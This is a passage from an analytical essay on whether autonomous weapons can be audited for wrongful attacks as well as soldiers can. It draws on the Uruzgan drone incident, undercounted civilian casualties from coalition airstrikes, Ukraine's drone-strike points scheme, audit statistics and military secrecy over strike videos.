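Armies can record the crews of remotely piloted aircraft much more thoroughly than a patrol on foot. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying 30 civilians in the Afghan province of Uruzgan and killed up to 23. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the convoy for hours and wrongly concluded that it was a Taliban force on its way to attack American and Afghan troops.

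The military had recordings of the drone's video and the crew's conversation, so investigators under Major General Timothy McHale could follow the mistake as it developed. The geographer Derek Gregory later used their file to reconstruct it in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the Predator drone's video and sent the crew messages about what they saw. The crew radioed information to a controller on the ground, who worked for the commander of the troops there. The controller stressed that no aircraft could attack without positive identification. A gunship that had also been watching the convoy left at 05:34, after which the troops depended on the Predator.

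The transcript shows how evidence of children grew weaker as it was passed to the commander. When the screeners reported a possible child, the drone's camera operator objected that children wouldn't be out at that hour. The transcript also records a remark that the screeners were quicker to report a child than a rifle. The crew eventually mentioned two possible children to the controller, who asked whether they were toddlers or teenagers. They told him teenagers, more or less, and he answered that a 12-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

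The helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were in the convoy. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, commanders then failed to report "ample evidence" of civilian casualties for nearly 12 hours.

McHale found that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that the vehicles posed no threat, according to the summary published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Six officers were punished, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

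An autonomous drone's log of the same flight would contain different evidence. Software that labels objects in video sorts them into the categories in its library, such as "building", "vehicle" and "person", the examples given by the Australian Army Research Centre. If "person" were the only category for people, the log would not record any uncertainty about age. If the library had separate categories for adults and children, the log might read "adult 0.62, child 0.34". An auditor would then know that the software had given some weight to a child being present, and could check the release rule to see whether that mattered.

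The talk in Uruzgan also shows that somebody raised the possibility of children, that the crew looked for reasons to dismiss it, and that the commander received a weaker version. A lawyer can use this as evidence about both precautions and guilt. It also helps an army decide what to fix. A low score for "child" calls for better software, whereas a crew that argues with its screeners may need different training or a direct line between the screeners and the commander.

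Recorded conversation has weaknesses as evidence, though. Crews joke and show off, and they may never voice the thought that mattered most. The transcript shows what the commander on the ground heard from the aircraft, but not how much of it he believed. Impatience at least doesn't affect a classifier's score, and engineers could replay the video with the children edited out to see whether the score changed the outcome.

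People outside the military have also used the Uruzgan file to study their own questions. Holder (2022), in *Compliance trap*, uses the incident to criticise the assumption that reducing breaches of IHL is the key to protecting civilians, a broader issue than the one McHale had to address.

### Recording without autonomy

The main objection to treating records as an advantage of autonomous weapons is that an army can buy recorders without buying autonomous targeting. The Predator over Uruzgan, for example, couldn't choose a target by itself, yet it left a detailed record.

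Two drones with the same cameras, radio link and memory can store the same video, positions and launch times, even if a remote crew decides when one fires and software decides for the other. The crewed drone can also run the other drone's detector and log its scores without letting it control the weapon. An auditor could then see every moment when the crew and the detector disagreed, such as when the crew saw only fighters and the detector gave "child" a high score.

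| Evidence about an attack | Soldier with a helmet camera | Drone with a remote crew | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the target | Often partial, because the camera points wherever the head does | Yes | Yes |
| Time of the shot | From the sound on the video | Yes | Yes |
| What people said as they decided | If the microphone picked it up | Yes, if the army records the crew | Only what they said before activation, if anyone recorded it |
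| Detector scores | Only if someone runs a detector on the video later | Yes, if a detector runs in the background | Yes |
| A rerun of the decision with one input changed | No | No | Yes, if the record is good enough |

The autonomous drone has an advantage over the crewed one only in the last row, and the crewed drone has the advantage in the row on speech. Heller argues that autonomous weapons don't really decide anything, because they carry out targeting rules that people programmed. If he is right, a court would want to examine the earlier human decision about which kinds of targets the weapon would attack. An army would need to make audio recordings of its planning meetings to have as good a record of that decision as it has of a drone crew's.

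Armies have started trying to record soldiers on foot, who are harder to record than drone crews. According to SOFX's *Body cameras spark controversy in Australian special forces*, the inspector-general's inquiry recommended body cameras for Australia's special forces, and General Angus Campbell, then head of the defence force, supported them as a tool for learning and record-keeping. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) lists the cameras among the reforms resulting directly from the inquiry.

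CONTACT's *ADF orders new MOHOC3 camera* (2024) reports that the Australian Defence Force ordered a combat camera for training, evidence collection and after-action review, and that the manufacturer designed it in less than a year. The Australian Department of Defence's *Military Police roll out body-worn cameras* (2025) announced that cameras would become standard equipment for military police in four more states and territories after a trial in Queensland. However, military police on a base have much more time to think about a camera than soldiers under fire.

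Video from a patrol is easy to store but slow to review. At 5 megabits a second, eight hours of video takes up 18 gigabytes, so a patrol of 12 with one camera each would fill 216 gigabytes in a day. That is less than half an hour of uncompressed video from a single drone camera. But a reviewer would have 96 hours of the patrol's footage to watch. An autonomous drone's log lists every launch, so a reviewer can go straight to the right minute. For the patrol, software could search the soundtrack for gunfire, though it would also pick up shots by the enemy and by other units.

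Military headsets could make separate cameras unnecessary. In October 2025 the American company Anduril unveiled EagleEye, a helmet system that puts maps, the positions of other soldiers and video from sensors in front of the wearer's eyes. A headset can display live video without saving it, so it would help an auditor only if the army orders a version with enough memory and requires soldiers to keep the footage. Headsets might eventually provide better evidence than helmet cameras, because some can track where the wearer's eyes are pointing, as Microsoft's HoloLens 2 does. If a military headset stored that data, an auditor could check whether a soldier had looked at a child next to the man he shot.

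### Switches, thoughts and resistance

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers switch their cameras off, a problem police forces have had for years. In New South Wales, officers could decide when to record, and the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, which oversees the police there, recommended requiring them to record whenever they used their legal powers. An officer who didn't start the camera, or who stopped it early, would have to document why. Every officer attending would have to film, so that one broken camera would matter less. The police have since made recording compulsory whenever officers exercise their powers, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Use of Body-Worn Video Cameras Is Now Mandatory for NSW Police Officers*.

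An army could copy these rules, and could buy cameras that constantly hold the last minute of video and save it when they detect a shot. Soldiers would still find ways around these measures, and mud and flat batteries would cause further gaps in the footage. An autonomous weapon that finds targets by camera can't attack while its camera is off. This is an advantage over infantry but not over crewed drones, because a remote crew also needs a camera to aim.

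Another reply is that a camera can't record thoughts. In the Blackman case, the appeal judges replaced murder with manslaughter because of new psychiatric evidence about his state of mind, even though the video was the same. Nobody can return a soldier to the same situation and state of mind with one fact changed to find out whether he would still have fired, but engineers can do something close to that with a weapon's software if they have the right files. Better helmet cameras would not remove this difference, so it is an advantage in principle.

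This advantage is narrow, however. A rerun shows what made the software fire. Whether a commander acted reasonably in sending the weapon to that road depends on the commander's thinking, which no one can rerun either. Engineers also can't rerun an attack if the drone destroyed the only copy of its record on impact.

Finally, soldiers may resist constant recording or behave differently because of it. SOFX reports that some Australian soldiers and veterans feared that cameras would affect decisions in battle and erode trust within the ranks. A writer in The Spectator Australia objected that analysts in offices thousands of kilometres away would pick apart decisions made while clearing houses. These worries are reasonable, given how much playback speed and camera position can change a viewer's judgement. But cameras were recommended because they might stop a soldier from killing a prisoner.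 It is hard to predict from police work how often a camera would do that, and how often it would instead make a soldier hesitate when a comrade's life depended on a shot.

A recorder won't make software hesitate, but it might change how the people responsible for the software behave. If programmers and officers know that a log could be used to convict them, they may write down fewer warnings or settle difficult questions by telephone. Recording a machine moves this problem from soldiers on patrol to people in offices, where helmet cameras have never been much use.

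Autonomous weapons are mostly easier to audit than infantry, because they already carry sensors and log the time of every launch, and no soldier has to be persuaded to wear a camera. They have almost no advantage in recording over remotely piloted drones. Investigators can rerun an autonomous weapon's software on the recorded data, but they have no crew conversation to review. An army that cared mainly about audits might well prefer to keep the crew and run the detection software in the background.

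Commanders control the recording in every case. They decide whether soldiers must wear helmet cameras, how long to keep a drone's files and who may see them, and their staff can delete files from either. According to The Queenslander, the inspector-general found that some Australian officers were so protective of their soldiers that they were "deliberately derailing authorised inquiries". Officers might feel less loyalty to a drone, but they could still want to protect themselves or the colleague who activated it.

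Some of the warning signs in Afghanistan were visible without video. The number of enemy dead rose while there were few Australian casualties, a pattern the inspector-general called "most unusual". Some commanders were alert to these figures and the accompanying rumours. Others were not, possibly because of "an abandonment of curiosity", according to the report. The Department of Defence's reforms now include a project to detect anomalies in operational reports. Autonomous weapons would produce such figures automatically, but commanders would still have to be willing to investigate anything unusual.

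## Whether records could establish parity with soldiers

An auditor needs the error rates of both machines and soldiers to tell whether machines make wrongful attacks more often. Totals such as the number of enemy dead can't show this, though they may prompt an investigation. A launch log can supply the number of engagements, but auditors can count only the wrongful attacks that somebody discovered.

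### How detection rates distort the comparison

If auditors never condemn a proper attack by mistake, the arithmetic is simple:

observed error rate = true error rate × detection rate

Here are three invented audits of 1,000 engagements each. The two columns for machines describe the same weapons, audited in different ways:

| | Soldiers | Machines, checked thoroughly | Machines, checked against their own labels |
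|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrongful attacks | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Wrongful attacks discovered | 16 | 40 | 5 |
| Observed error rate | 1.6% | 4% | 0.5% |

The soldiers make 60% more wrongful attacks than the machines, but the bottom row alone makes the machines look two and a half times as dangerous, because they are checked more thoroughly. With these true rates, the machines will look worse whenever auditors are more than 1.6 times as likely to discover a machine's wrongful attack as a soldier's.

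The last column has the opposite problem. If the software mistook a farmer's truck for a military one, the truck is labeled "military truck" in its log, and a reviewer who accepts the label finds nothing wrong. The reviewer would still catch some errors, such as an attack outside the permitted area. But if reviewers detected 10% of wrongful attacks, the machines could make such attacks in 15% of their engagements and have a recorded rate of 1.5%, slightly better than the soldiers'.

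Auditors can also condemn proper attacks. If they wrongly condemn 2% of proper attacks, the recorded error rate of the thoroughly checked machines rises from 4% to 5.9%. False alarms distort the recorded rate most when wrongful attacks are rare. With a true error rate of 1%, the same auditors would find 8 wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements and wrongly condemn about 20 proper ones.

An auditor who knew the detection rate could correct for it by dividing the recorded rate of 4% by 0.8 to get the true rate of 5%. The comparison with soldiers therefore depends on the detection rate, which armies rarely measure.

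### What military reviews have missed

The best evidence about detection rates comes from the American-led air war against Islamic State. Human crews carried out the attacks, but the military reviewed them largely from its own video and logs, much as an army might review attacks by an autonomous weapon.

For *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: a small town, a suburban municipality and a crowded neighbourhood of Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had bombed there under Islamic State's rule. At each one they interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and checked satellite images. They also mapped which nearby houses Islamic State had used.

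Iraq's own air force had bombed some of the sites, so they asked the coalition to compare all 103 with its strike log. Coalition analysts accepted a strike as probably theirs only if the log showed one within 50 metres. Khan and Gopal thought this too strict and also calculated the result for 600 metres:

| | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Survey, logged strike within 50 metres | 30 | 6 (20%) |
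| Survey, logged strike within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) |
| Coalition's figures for all of Iraq | More than 14,000 | 89 (0.6%) |

On the ground, about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate. If the rate on the ground held across Iraq, the coalition detected about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians.

That assumption is doubtful, because three areas can't represent a whole country. With only 30 strikes in the strictest group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 39%. The coalition may also have counted several bombed sites as one strike. But even 8% would be 12 times the official rate, and the survey left out western Mosul, which may have suffered the most civilian deaths.

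A strike that kills civilians isn't necessarily wrongful. In about a third of the deadly strikes, the civilians seem to have been near a real Islamic State target. In about half, Khan and Gopal found no such target nearby, though one could have left before they arrived. Perhaps one in ten of all strikes therefore hit a place with no military purpose.

The survey also found errors in the log. An air force captain had told the journalists that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" for where its weapons landed. But a video published by the coalition showed a direct hit on a water plant, and the nearest strike in the log was 600 metres away. An auditor using such a log can't be sure how many engagements took place, let alone how many were wrongful.

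An attacker's own labels can hide an error. In September 2015, for example, the coalition bombed two houses in Mosul, killing the wife, daughter, brother and nephew of Basim Razzo, an account manager. It then posted video of the attack with a caption calling the houses a car-bomb factory. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) reports that analysts had treated men opening and closing a gate for cars as a sign that Islamic State controlled access to the building. The analysts saw no weapons but reasoned that the group hid them. Until journalists raised the case, the coalition did not count the four dead as civilians in its public figures.

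*Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) examined 1,311 of the military's at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan, reporting for The New York Times, had sued to obtain the assessments. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. Investigators had visited the site in one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

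Military reviewers relied mostly on video, which was often too short. After a strike in Mosul in January 2017, they saw no civilian casualties in 82 seconds of footage and rejected a report that there had been some. Sixteen civilians had died, which the military acknowledged in September 2020 after years of questions from a newspaper.

The newspaper's reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had judged credible and about three dozen others. Where outsiders had already investigated on the ground, the military's death tolls roughly matched theirs. In the other credible cases, the reporters found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. An audit can therefore identify an attack that harmed civilians but still badly undercount the casualties.

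The difference between the military's records and the reporters' findings that matters most for this argument concerns mistaken identity. The records listed it as a factor in 4% of cases, but the reporters found it to be a major factor in 17% of the incidents they visited. These percentages cover different sets of strikes, and the reporters didn't choose their sites at random. Still, Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague had written in 2018 that the military would probably undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground.

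Afghanistan fits his explanation, because the United States had many troops there. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis paper that Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, identifies misidentification as the primary cause of civilian casualties in that war. This doesn't prove his explanation, since the two wars differed in other ways. Misidentification is also the error that an autonomous weapon's own labels would conceal.

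### Soldiers can walk to the body

*In Search of Answers*, a study by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, covers a longer period and includes ground troops. It analysed 228 American investigations of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators interviewed civilian witnesses in 21.5% of the cases and visited the site in 16%, according to Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm*. When they did neither, they rarely explained why.

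These percentages measure how carefully the military investigated. They do not show how many wrongful attacks it missed, because the researchers could study only incidents that the military had decided to investigate and whose files it had released. Investigators do not always need to visit the site. Mahanty, who co-wrote the study, reports in *In Search of Answers* (2020) that 78% of the Afghan investigations confirmed the harm without a site visit or an interview. Military records can evidently confirm many cases that somebody already suspects, but a high confirmation rate gives no information about attacks that nobody suspected.

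Mahanty also describes a killing in which the soldiers were close enough to check the site afterward. On 15 June 2008, American troops in eastern Afghanistan saw Naiz Mohamed and his son digging beside a road and thought they were planting a bomb. Four soldiers looked through different scopes, but none could see the irrigation trench from where they were. After warning shots brought no reaction, a soldier killed Mohamed. The squad then went to the spot, found the trench and reported the mistake. An officer investigated for 40 days, interviewed people from Mohamed's community and wrote more than 92 pages.

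The squad discovered that error by walking over, which a drone can't do. No recording had exposed it. Lewis's paper likewise notes that civilian casualties from air attacks in Afghanistan were harder to confirm afterwards than others. The Intercept's *U.S. Military Rarely Visits Bomb Sites or Talks to Survivors* (2020) cites an unpublished Defense Department study of cases in which ground forces had found civilian casualties. In 90% of them, the first assessment from the air had missed those casualties. If the cases were typical, first assessments from the air detected 10% of cases with civilian casualties, the same rate as the hypothetical machines that auditors checked against the machines' own labels.

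It isn't obvious whether auditors would detect a larger share of wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons or by soldiers. Autonomous weapons keep better logs than soldiers, who can inspect the result of an attack but may lie about it. However, armies will often send the weapons where they have no troops to do this inspection. The answer could vary from place to place within the same war.

### Points for confirmed hits in Ukraine

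Ukraine already audits drone attacks on a large scale. Under its Army of Drones Bonus scheme, units upload video of their strikes, and reviewers check what each strike hit before awarding points. Units exchange the points for drones and other equipment. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that video had confirmed nearly 820,000 hits during 2025, or more than 2,200 a day.

This undermines the objection that autonomous weapons would record too much footage for anyone to audit. Ukraine pays for the reviews for military reasons, to reward units that hit valuable targets and to stop others from exaggerating. The scheme can also encourage restraint, since it has awarded ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing one.

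Ukraine's archive of drone strike videos can't supply an error rate. A reviewer has to decide whether the drone hit a tank or a soldier, and a hit can count as genuine even if the soldier was trying to surrender. Units also choose what to upload. They have good reason to submit video of a burning tank but not of a strike on a civilian's car, so the archive leaves out many of the attacks an auditor would most want to see. To estimate an error rate, Ukraine would have to require video of every launch, including the misses, and send people to check a sample of the targets, many of which are in territory that Russia controls.

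The archive could still be useful as a baseline. People fly most of the drones, so it contains far more evidence about attacks by human operators than anyone had in Iraq.

### How many engagements auditors must check

Suppose auditors can establish ground truth for every attack they examine. They still need to examine enough attacks.

If reviewers check *n* engagements and find no wrongful ones, the highest true error rate *p* still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by *n* gives a good approximation. For 300 engagements, *p* is just under 1%, so 300 clean checks show only that the weapon probably errs less than once in 100 attacks. A single wrongful attack among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

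Comparing machines with soldiers takes more checks, because both rates are uncertain. The standard formula for the number needed on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true error rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. The rarer the errors, the more checks the auditors need:

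| Machines' error rate | Soldiers' error rate | Checks needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | About 1,055 |
| 2% | 3% | About 3,800 |
| 0.5% | 0.8% | About 11,250 |

Parity is even harder to establish if machines and soldiers are equally good. A small sample can miss a real difference, so finding none proves little. The auditors would have to rule out that machines are worse by more than some margin. If machines and soldiers each make wrongful attacks in 5% of engagements and the margin is one percentage point, the auditors would need to check about 5,900 engagements for each.

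All these figures assume that one error doesn't make another more likely, which is a poor assumption for drones that run identical software. If one drone misidentifies a farm trailer, the others probably will too. If attacks come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same group, the number of checks needed rises from 1,055 to about 2,000. Soldiers in one platoon also share habits and orders, but a software fault can spread to an entire army overnight.

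Investigating 1,055 cases as thoroughly as Mohamed's death would be impractical. At 40 days each, they would take one officer about 116 years. A team that only had to find out who was hit could work much faster, but it would still have to reach each site.

### Checks only where investigators can go

Sites that investigators can't reach bias an audit much as lost records do, and checking more of the reachable sites doesn't remove the bias. Suppose machines make 400 attacks in territory that the army later captures, 3% of them wrongful, and 600 in territory it never reaches, 10% of them wrongful. Investigators who check all 400 accessible sites will report a rate of 3% with great statistical confidence, when the true rate across all 1,000 attacks is 7.2%.

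There is good reason to expect such a gap, because an army with no troops in an area also has fewer informants there and knows less about which buildings families use. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul to kill two snipers. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had stored inside, and more than 100 civilians died. Neither American nor Iraqi forces had known that people were sheltering there. According to Just Security, a team of 12 investigators spent several weeks on the case and learned things they could not have learned from the military's records. They could do this because Iraqi forces had advanced into the area.

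Survivors' circumstances can also bias which attacks are investigated. A family that lives near a city and knows a journalist is more likely to get an investigation than one that fled. Razzo had studied in Michigan, and a relative at Yale wrote about the attack in The New York Times. Even so, he waited 15 months for the coalition to confirm that it had bombed his home.

Investigators who can't reach a site should count it as unknown instead of dropping it from the sample. If they draw 300 attacks at random, reach 200 sites and find 10 wrongful attacks, dropping the other 100 gives an error rate of 5%. But the sample's true error rate is 3.3% if all the unreached attacks were proper, and 36.7% if all were wrongful. Neither extreme is plausible, but the checks alone establish only that the rate is somewhere in that range.

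### Different situations and new software

Machines and soldiers will also face different situations, which can reverse a comparison even when auditors discover every error:

| | Machines | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 18 wrongful in 900 (2%) | 2 wrongful in 200 (1%) |
| City | 15 wrongful in 100 (15%) | 80 wrongful in 800 (10%) |
| Total | 33 wrongful in 1,000 (3.3%) | 82 wrongful in 1,000 (8.2%) |

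In this invented war, the soldiers do better in both the city and the country. The machines have the better total only because the army gives them the easier job. Comparing the two places separately solves the problem here, but a real auditor would also have to consider the time of day, the type of target, how urgently troops needed help and how common real targets were in each area.

Comparisons between real wars have the same problem. Lewis reports more than 500 civilian casualties from shootings at checkpoints and convoys in Iraq in the first half of 2005, eight times the highest figure for a similar period in Afghanistan. Lewis warns against concluding much from the difference, because the two countries had different roads, traffic and positions of forces.

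Common Dreams (2013) reports that Lewis also analysed military data from Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 and found drone strikes "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement than strikes by crewed aircraft. This contradicted President Obama's claim that conventional air power was less precise. Remote crews flew the drones, so the result isn't evidence about autonomy, but it shows that an army can calculate casualty rates when it keeps suitable records. Before attributing the difference to the drones themselves, an auditor would need to know whether drones and crewed aircraft flew the same kinds of mission. Part of the difference could also come from detecting more of the casualties, if drones stayed to film the aftermath more often than jets did.

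A lower rate of wrongful attacks per engagement can hide a rise in their total number. If soldiers make 1,000 attacks and 8% are wrongful, that is 80 wrongful attacks. If machines make attacking so easy that the army launches 3,000 attacks and 5% are wrongful, that is 150. Lewis thinks something similar happened with precise missiles. He told Khan that the military used them to make attacks it might not have made before, such as attacks in city streets, instead of to reduce the risk to civilians.

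Software updates also make earlier checks less informative. Suppose engineers retrain the detector after 300 clean checks and install the new version on every drone. If auditors then check 20 attacks by the new version and find no errors, those checks alone are compatible with an error rate as high as 14%. The earlier checks still provide some evidence, because the drone has the same camera and perhaps the same release rule. Engineers can also run the new detector on the old recordings. That would reveal new errors in situations the old version had recorded, but not in places where only the new version would fly.

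How much of the earlier evidence still applies after an update depends on what changed. A new map display should hardly matter, but a retrained detector could behave differently in every situation. An army that retrains its detector every month may never collect 1,055 checks of any one version.

Soldiers' error rates also change. In Afghanistan, civilian casualties caused by the NATO-led force fell after commanders tightened guidance and training in 2009. Reliable figures only became available that year, eight years into the war, and collecting them required new reporting rules and dedicated staff. Early in a war, then, there may be no reliable figure for soldiers against which to compare autonomous weapons.

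### A fairer test

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, complain that a systematic comparison of machines and soldiers is "completely absent" from the legal debate. They propose starting with the separate judgments an attack requires. An attacker who sees a parked truck full of building supplies, for example, has to recognise that it is a vehicle, then that it is a truck, then that it is civilian, and finally that its load is harmless. Researchers could test people and machines on each judgment and work out which is likely to do better.

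If researchers ran such tests on staged scenes, they could show soldiers and autonomous weapons identical scenes, and they would discover every error because they would know what was in the truck. But the tests would be less realistic than combat. A soldier in a simulator isn't afraid of dying, and a detector that does well on a test range may fail on a road full of vehicles its designers never considered. Good test results would justify a careful field trial but wouldn't replace it.

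A field trial could work like this:

1. **Fix the definitions.** Before the trial, both sides agree on what counts as an engagement and what makes one wrongful. They include attacks that missed or only wounded people.
2. **Register every engagement as it happens,** in numbered entries.
3. **Record both sides identically.** The simplest comparison is between autonomous drones and remotely piloted ones with the same cameras, because footage from infantry is patchier.
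4. **Assign missions by lot.** When either kind of drone could do the job, chance decides which one goes. Commanders would refuse in emergencies, but they could accept it for attacks planned days ahead.
5. **Draw engagements at random for ground checks.** The draw has to include attacks that the video review has cleared. Where possible, the investigators shouldn't know whether a machine or a crew made the attack.
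6. **Report each software version separately,** and publish the number of sites that nobody could reach.

Random ground checks are the most important part because they measure the detection rate instead of assuming it. Suppose reviewers watch video of 1,000 engagements, flag 40 as wrongful and clear 960. Investigators visit all 40 and confirm them, then visit a random 240 of the 960 and find 6 more wrongful attacks. That is 2.5% of the sample, which suggests about 24 wrongful attacks among all 960. The best estimate is then 64 in total, so the video review caught about 63% of them. Applying the same procedure to both autonomous weapons and soldiers gives two corrected rates that auditors can fairly compare.

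If random visits are impossible, auditors can compare two independent lists. Say the army's review finds 40 wrongful attacks, a local human rights group finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The group found 12 of the army's 40, or 30%. If it also found about 30% of all wrongful attacks, there were about 100 in total, and the army detected about 40% of them. This method fails when the lists aren't independent. For example, if both draw on the same news reports, the overlap grows and the estimated total is too low.

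Lists from the war against Islamic State would probably fail that condition. Khan found that about 37% of the reports the military accepted came from earlier ground investigations by journalists or other outsiders. Mahanty, writing about much the same period, attributes 88% of credible cases to the military's own reports. These figures are hard to reconcile, so auditors would first have to establish who had reported each case to whom.

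An army can count friendly fire errors without an outside list. It knows where its own soldiers and vehicles were, so it should discover nearly every attack on them. Trabucco and Heller note that friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. An army could compare machines and soldiers on friendly fire with a high detection rate for both. The comparison would be less informative about attacks on civilians, because an army can fit its own vehicles with transponders, which civilian vehicles lack.

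Running the software in the background on piloted drones would allow its decisions to be compared with the crew's in exactly the same situations. Cases where the two agreed would not show which was better, so investigators could concentrate on the disagreements and would need far fewer visits. But if the software would have fired and the crew held back, there would be no wreckage to inspect, and investigators would have to identify the people who would have been hit, such as the driver of a truck that has since left.

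## Whether states would keep and release the records

The army that made the attacks holds the list of engagements and most of the video, so outsiders can compare machines with soldiers only if the army lets them.

The unit that launched the drone would normally see the record first, and could ground every drone with the same detector that afternoon. Military investigators might see it next, then prosecutors if there were signs of a crime. Judges would see it only if somebody brought a case, and legislators only if the government chose to share it or had to by law. Another state, such as the one where the truck burned, could ask for the record but usually couldn't compel its release. The public would see whatever officials published, a court released or somebody leaked.

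An army can repair a fault or prosecute an officer without publishing the record. Showing parity between autonomous weapons and soldiers is different because the people who need convincing are mostly outside the army, such as legislators voting on money for the weapons or governments considering a ban. An army could conclude from secret records that its drones make fewer wrongful attacks than its soldiers do, but outsiders would be unable to check.

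### Why armies keep footage secret

Some of the reasons for withholding the records are good. The hypothetical drone that attacked the truck held its fire while its software was tracking a person within 40 metres. An enemy who learned that rule could protect trucks by having a soldier walk beside each one, and a mannequin might also work. The video would show how sharp the drone's camera was, and the flight data would show how high it flew and how long it waited.

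The scores could be more useful to an enemy than the video. If a truck under one kind of netting scored 0.91 and a truck under another scored 0.60, the enemy would know that the second kind hides trucks better. Updating the detector might not help much, because netting that hides a truck from one version may also work against the next. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that small changes to a picture can make a neural network misclassify it, and that separately trained networks also misclassify many of the altered pictures.

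Other reasons protect the people responsible for the attack, and they fade at different speeds:

| Reason for secrecy | What the record could reveal | How long the reason lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | The drone's route, height and waiting time | Weeks or months, unless the army keeps flying the same way |
| Sensors | How much detail the camera captures at a given distance | Years, until the army replaces the camera |
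| Deception | Scores and the release rule | As long as similar software is in use |
| Legal liability | What the officer knew about traffic on the road | Decades for war crimes, less for most claims for damages |
| Embarrassment | An attack that a minister had praised | Often until the minister leaves office, sometimes longer |

Liability lasts longest because many countries set no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, and neither does the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

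All five reasons can apply to a single recording, so it is hard to tell which one led officials to withhold it. The executive order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009 barred officials from classifying anything to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment. But an official with either motive can usually say truthfully that the video also reveals something about the camera. A reviewer could test that excuse by asking for a blurred copy, or for the officer's orders without the video. If the ministry refuses those too, it is probably not withholding the video to protect the camera.

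Governments also argue that images of wrongdoing could provoke attacks on their troops. The Obama administration used this argument in 2009 to withhold photographs related to the abuse of detainees in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Congress passed a law that year allowing the defense secretary to do so. The danger may have been real, but this reasoning gives states the most cause to hide the recordings that look worst, so the ones they published would be the least troubling.

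### Baghdad, Kunduz and the Caribbean

On 12 July 2007, two American Apache helicopters fired on a group of men in Baghdad, some of them armed. The crews killed about a dozen people, including the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his colleague Saeed Chmagh. They also fired on a van that had stopped to help the wounded, injuring two children inside. A gun camera recorded the attacks and the crews' conversation.

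The army investigated and cleared the crews. Reuters requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act but didn't get it. Dean Yates, then Reuters' Baghdad bureau chief, said two generals had shown him less than three minutes of it at a private briefing. He came away thinking that the crew had decided to shoot when Noor-Eldeen peered round a corner with a camera that looked like a weapon. The longer recording shows that the crew had already asked for and received permission to fire.

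The public saw the video in April 2010, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning leaked it to WikiLeaks. Central Command then said it couldn't find its own copy, according to the Associated Press. WikiLeaks published a recording of about 39 minutes but gave more prominence to a version less than half as long. Critics complained that the short version did little to draw viewers' attention to the men's weapons.

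The military published much more about an attack in Kunduz, Afghanistan, though still not the video. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for about half an hour and killed 42 people. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates. The crew thought they were attacking a different building, which Taliban fighters had seized. A fault in the aircraft's electronics had stopped it from sending live video to headquarters.

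In April 2016 Central Command released a redacted investigation of about 3,000 pages. It described the crew's confusion over the target in detail and listed many human and equipment failures. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and none faced criminal charges. Readers can learn more from the report about why the attack happened than from any short clip, but they have to trust the investigators' account of what the gunship's sensors showed.

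MSF asked for an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a body set up under the First Additional Protocol. The commission offered its services within days, but it needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and never received it.

On 2 September 2025 the American military attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it said was carrying drugs from Venezuela, and killed 11 people. Within hours, President Trump posted about half a minute of video that showed the boat exploding. The clip didn't show that two men had survived the first strike, or that the military had attacked again about 40 minutes later and killed them. The Washington Post described the killing of the survivors in detail in late November, and the White House confirmed the second strike a few days later.

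Those 40 minutes matter because the law of war protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting. The Pentagon's own law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. (Many lawyers deny that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug traffickers at all, in which case the first strike was unlawful too.)

Admiral Frank Bradley, who had ordered the second strike, showed the video to senior lawmakers behind closed doors on 4 December. After watching it, the Democrat Jim Himes called it "one of the most troubling things" he had seen in public service, while the Republican Tom Cotton said that the men had been trying to turn the boat over and "stay in the fight". The public could not check either description against the video.

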